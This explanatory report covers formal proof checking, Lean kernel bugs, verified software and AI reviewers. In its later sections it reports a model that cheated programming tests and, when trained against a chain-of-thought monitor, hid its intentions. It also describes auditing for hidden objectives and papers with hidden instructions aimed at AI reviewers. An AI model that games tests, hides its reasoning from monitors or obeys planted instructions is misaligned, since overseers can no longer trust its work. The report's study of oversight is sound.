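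Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician in Kyoto, claimed a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. It filled about 500 pages and depended on Mochizuki's own theory, which few experts had the time or background to learn. That November, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof must convince other mathematicians and that convincing them is the author's job.

In 2018 the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that one essential step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal he edited published the papers in 2021, with him excluded from the decision, but most specialists outside his circle remained unconvinced.

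Both sides of the dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture could read every page, so further disclosure would not have helped. They disagreed about whether one step was valid, which is the kind of question a proof checker is designed to settle. But someone first has to write the step in a formal language the checker can read. If only Mochizuki's supporters claim to understand the step, they have to write it, and a failed attempt would not prove that nobody else could succeed.

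### A true theorem that leaves people no wiser

A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true without giving anyone an understanding of why. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI-written proof of a problem that its author had once worked on and given to others. The author believed the proof was correct but thought it would be easier to prove the result themselves than to work out the AI's argument. The text was well written on the surface but introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition.

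Even a proof that follows a familiar route can differ from what experts know. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers it drew on. The proof is valid and follows the classical strategy, but several intermediate results are narrower than the published ones or use different definitions. A number theorist who knows the papers would therefore still have to study the code.

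STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, now tests whether authors understand their own papers. Each submission to the 2027 meeting needs a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list of submissions had 1,665 entries in November, compared with about 800 at earlier meetings. The committee also limited each author to five submissions, but it lets authors and reviewers use AI.

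The video requirement is sensible but easy to game, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time. A good question would be what goes wrong if a particular assumption is dropped.

### Does the statement mean what people think?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the right one. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false.

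That slip would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone wrote "n = 4" instead of "n is at least 3", the kernel would accept a proof of a special case that Fermat had proved.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290 (13 per cent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covers the main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it does.

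Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, scattered through more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena Project post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

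People who publish formal proofs can overstate them without meaning to. *The Footprint Moved*, from the personal website Artificial Wasteland, checked the site's 26 Lean files against the descriptions on its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. This is a small sample from one site, but the errors were in the descriptions, which only a reader could check.

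In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts support a coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. Later proofs build on earlier definitions, so a subtly wrong definition can affect many proofs before anyone notices.

### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is also software, and it has had faults. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which made it possible to "prove" anything. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready one hour after they received a report of the bug. The flaw affected every version before the fix, according to Lutra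 Security's *CVE-2026-72844*.

The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel written by another programmer. Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had a different one. The proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

Two independent checkers would very rarely both accept a bad proof that arose by chance. But an attacker, or an AI that keeps trying until a proof passes, will look for a bad proof that both accept, much as Jia Tan put the xz backdoor where reviewers seldom looked.

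Paulson (2026), a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI specialised in security, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, although the researcher was searching for mistakes and Paulson was asking about false proofs that had slipped through in use.

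The July bug was unlikely to affect honest users, because triggering it required specially written code that bypassed Lean's ordinary checks. But the software around the kernel can also mislead honest users. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean split up text that made it display a nonsensical proof as checked.

Lean's developers have since added four more kernels. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. Lean's original kernel checked the proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language.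 An error would now have to get past kernels with different origins.

Proof checking still requires scarce experts, because few people understand these kernels in depth, but it gives those experts much less to understand. A few specialists can support thousands of unread proofs by keeping a small, stable program correct.

### Verified software and repeated builds

Engineers can also apply formal proof to software. They write down what a program must do and prove that the code does it for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

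There is good evidence that proof checking works. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, came with a formal proof of its central part. In about six years of computing time, the researchers found no case where that part produced wrong code, although they had found errors in parts the proof did not cover.

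The remaining faults tend to lie outside what the proof covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions about the surrounding parts, such as the operating system, and from mistakes in specifications and tools.

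Repeating a build independently is a check that takes less work, and it would have helped in the xz case. If two people build the same source code on separate machines and get identical files, neither machine has added anything, unless both have the same fault. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from the software collection of NixOS, a version of Linux. Between 69 and 91 per cent were identical, depending on the year, and the share rose over time. The rest differed mostly for innocent reasons, such as a date stamped into the file.

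A backdoor in the source code would appear in both copies, so a match does not mean that the program is safe. But proving that two things are the same could still be useful for AI. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the model they tested, and a regulator could later confirm that the company was running that exact model. This would close one gap in embedded evaluation without requiring the regulator to understand the model.

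### Nobody can yet state the theorem "this AI system is safe"

A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and for some systems people can write one. In the water utility described at the beginning of this report, an engineer could require that the dose of chlorine never exceed 4 milligrams per litre, whatever the inputs. Proving this would give more assurance than any number of tests. But the program could meet the requirement by adding no chlorine at all, so the engineer needs a lower limit too. Both limits keep the water safe only if the sensor measuring the river is accurate. A proof that MCAS followed its specification would not have saved the two Boeing aircraft, because the specification let MCAS push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

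The difficulty is much greater for a general-purpose AI model. Suppose the model must never give an answer that helps someone make a biological weapon. Whether an answer helps depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, and nobody has a mathematical definition of any of these. Researchers can prove narrower things about neural networks, for example that changing an image very slightly will not change how a small network classifies it.

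*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, specify which effects are acceptable, and use a verifier to show that the AI meets the specification within that model. This could work for a power grid or a chemical plant, where engineers already have good models. It is much less promising for a chatbot that talks to a billion people, because the guarantee would only be as good as the model of those people.

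The software around an AI model is a better target for formal proof. "A program in this test environment cannot send data to the internet" is close to a statement that computer scientists know how to formalise. A proof of it would have addressed one of the failures in the Hugging Face attack, provided the engineers had set up the real machines as the proof assumed.

Many other questions have no quick mechanical test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that AI agents do well at programming partly because other programs can check their output and mistakes show up quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer, and nobody can confirm that a long-range plan was the best available. An overseer who wants a machine's help with such questions has to rely on the machine's judgement.

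### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

An AI reviewer reads code, documents or another model's actions and reports what looks wrong. It can examine far more than people can, and it doesn't need a formal specification. But it doesn't prove its verdicts, so its value depends on how often they are right.

Planted faults give the clearest measurements of how well AI review works. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers hid 63 faults in widely used open-source programs. Seven teams entered systems that combined AI models with conventional testing tools. Together the systems found 54 of the faults (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

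These results are impressive, and the benchmark scores that Anthropic cited for 2026 suggest that models have become much stronger since. But 86 per cent was the combined score of seven systems, and a project that used only one would have missed more. All seven systems also missed the same nine faults, so adding similar reviewers might not catch such faults.

Missed faults are hard to count unless some were planted deliberately. John Regehr and Vsevolod Livinskii had this problem when testing Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler has preserved a program's meaning. Developers can investigate a false alarm, but a missed alarm leaves no trace. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, they solved the problem by generating pairs of programs that they knew behaved differently and checking whether Alive2 reported the difference. Anyone who relies on an AI reviewer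 could test it in much the same way.

False alarms matter as well, because most of what a reviewer reads is fine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious fault, and an AI reviewer catches 90 per cent of faulty changes but also flags 5 per cent of good ones. It will flag

0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 ≈ 59 changes,

of which only nine are faulty. Someone who understands the code must still pick out the nine, and the tenth faulty change gets through among 941 that nobody had a reason to look at.

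An AI reviewer can make its findings much easier to sort by supplying evidence that a machine can check. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe in *AI meets Cryptography 2* how their company's AI auditor found a critical flaw in OpenVM, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The tool included a small working demonstration with its report, so staff could quickly decide that the finding was worth passing on. They still had to work out the flaw's full impact and which projects it affected. The company sells the tool, and one success doesn't show how often it fails, but the principle is sound because running a demonstration shows whether it works.

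A short demonstration of a fault helps only with faults that the reviewer finds. It can't show that a program has no faults, which is usually what overseers want to know before they approve a release.

### Reviewing other models

AI reviewers have done less well at finding hidden faults in AI models than in code. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested AI investigators on the model with a hidden objective that human teams had examined in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. A single investigator identified the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that ran many investigators and combined their findings did so in 42 per cent. All three human teams with access to the model's weights and training data had succeeded.

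The comparison is rough because the tools and the time available differed, and 2026 models would probably do better. Repeating the investigation improved the result from 13 to 42 per cent by catching things that a single attempt missed, so some of the failures were due to chance rather than a permanent inability to find the problem.

Monitoring a model while it works is easier if the monitor can read its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a weaker model to monitor one that had learned to cheat the tests while training on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. Being weaker mattered little because the cheating model often wrote down its intentions. When the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning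 that the monitor flagged, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

That approach is growing somewhat less effective because visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how frontier models work, as the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Adding more AI reviewers helps only as far as they make different mistakes, and there is evidence that many don't.

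*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has four options, two models guessing independently among the three wrong ones would agree 33 per cent of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share errors. Companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

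Multiple-choice questions are very different from security reviews, so the 60 per cent figure may not apply to code. Until someone measures the figure for code, though, it makes common-cause failure the safer assumption. The trend is also discouraging, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

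Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the quality of the answers. A model from the same family as the one under review is therefore a poor choice for the only reviewer, which was its role in the Hugging Face inquiry.

Someone who knows that an AI will review their work can write it to influence the AI's verdict. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, telling AI reviewers to give favourable assessments. An attacker could put similar instructions in a program's comments. A human reader would ignore such instructions or be alarmed by them, so a mixed team of people and different models is harder to fool than people or models alone.

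### What happens to the reviewers' skill

Even a very good AI reviewer can weaken oversight over time if the people working with it stop practising. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of effective human oversight. At the least demanding level, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so they must be able to do work they have probably not done for some time.

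The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. They compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and the three months after.

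| Period | AI used in the examination? | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The appointment date determined whether a doctor used AI, which made it harder for doctors to keep the difficult patients for one method.

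But the study compared two periods, and the clinics did 795 examinations in the first and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed in the second. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, yet doctors using it in these clinics found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. A change in workload or patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

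*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had used software for years to automate its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer knew how to do parts of the work, though they were still responsible for it.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop. The software worked well, so people relied on it and paid less attention to what it was doing. They practised less and checked its results less carefully, so they became less able to notice that anything was missing and more dependent on the software. Managers did not see the problem either, because the accounts kept coming out on time.

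The study covers one firm, and its evidence is mainly what staff told interviewers afterwards. It includes no test of their skills from before the automation, and some of them may never have known the work well. Losing a skill can also be reasonable when the new tools are better, as it was when calculators replaced long division. It becomes a problem when the firm still needs somebody to catch the software's errors or do the work without it.

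Two experiments cited by Zhu and colleagues suggest that how people use AI matters a good deal for learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students at Harvard learned more with a carefully designed AI tutor than in class. Both experiments studied people acquiring a skill, so they apply more directly to training new auditors than to experts who already have the skill.

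An organisation can protect its reviewers' skill by having them do some of the work unaided. A team that reviews 200 code changes a month with AI could pick 20 at random for someone to review before seeing the AI's findings, and then compare the two sets of findings. This gives 240 comparisons a year. Faults that only the person found show what the AI misses, and a growing number that only the AI found may be an early sign that the person's skill is slipping. If faults are rare, the team will need to plant some to learn much from 240 changes. The practice also slows a tenth of the reviews, so a team that adopted AI because it had too few experts will be tempted to skip it.
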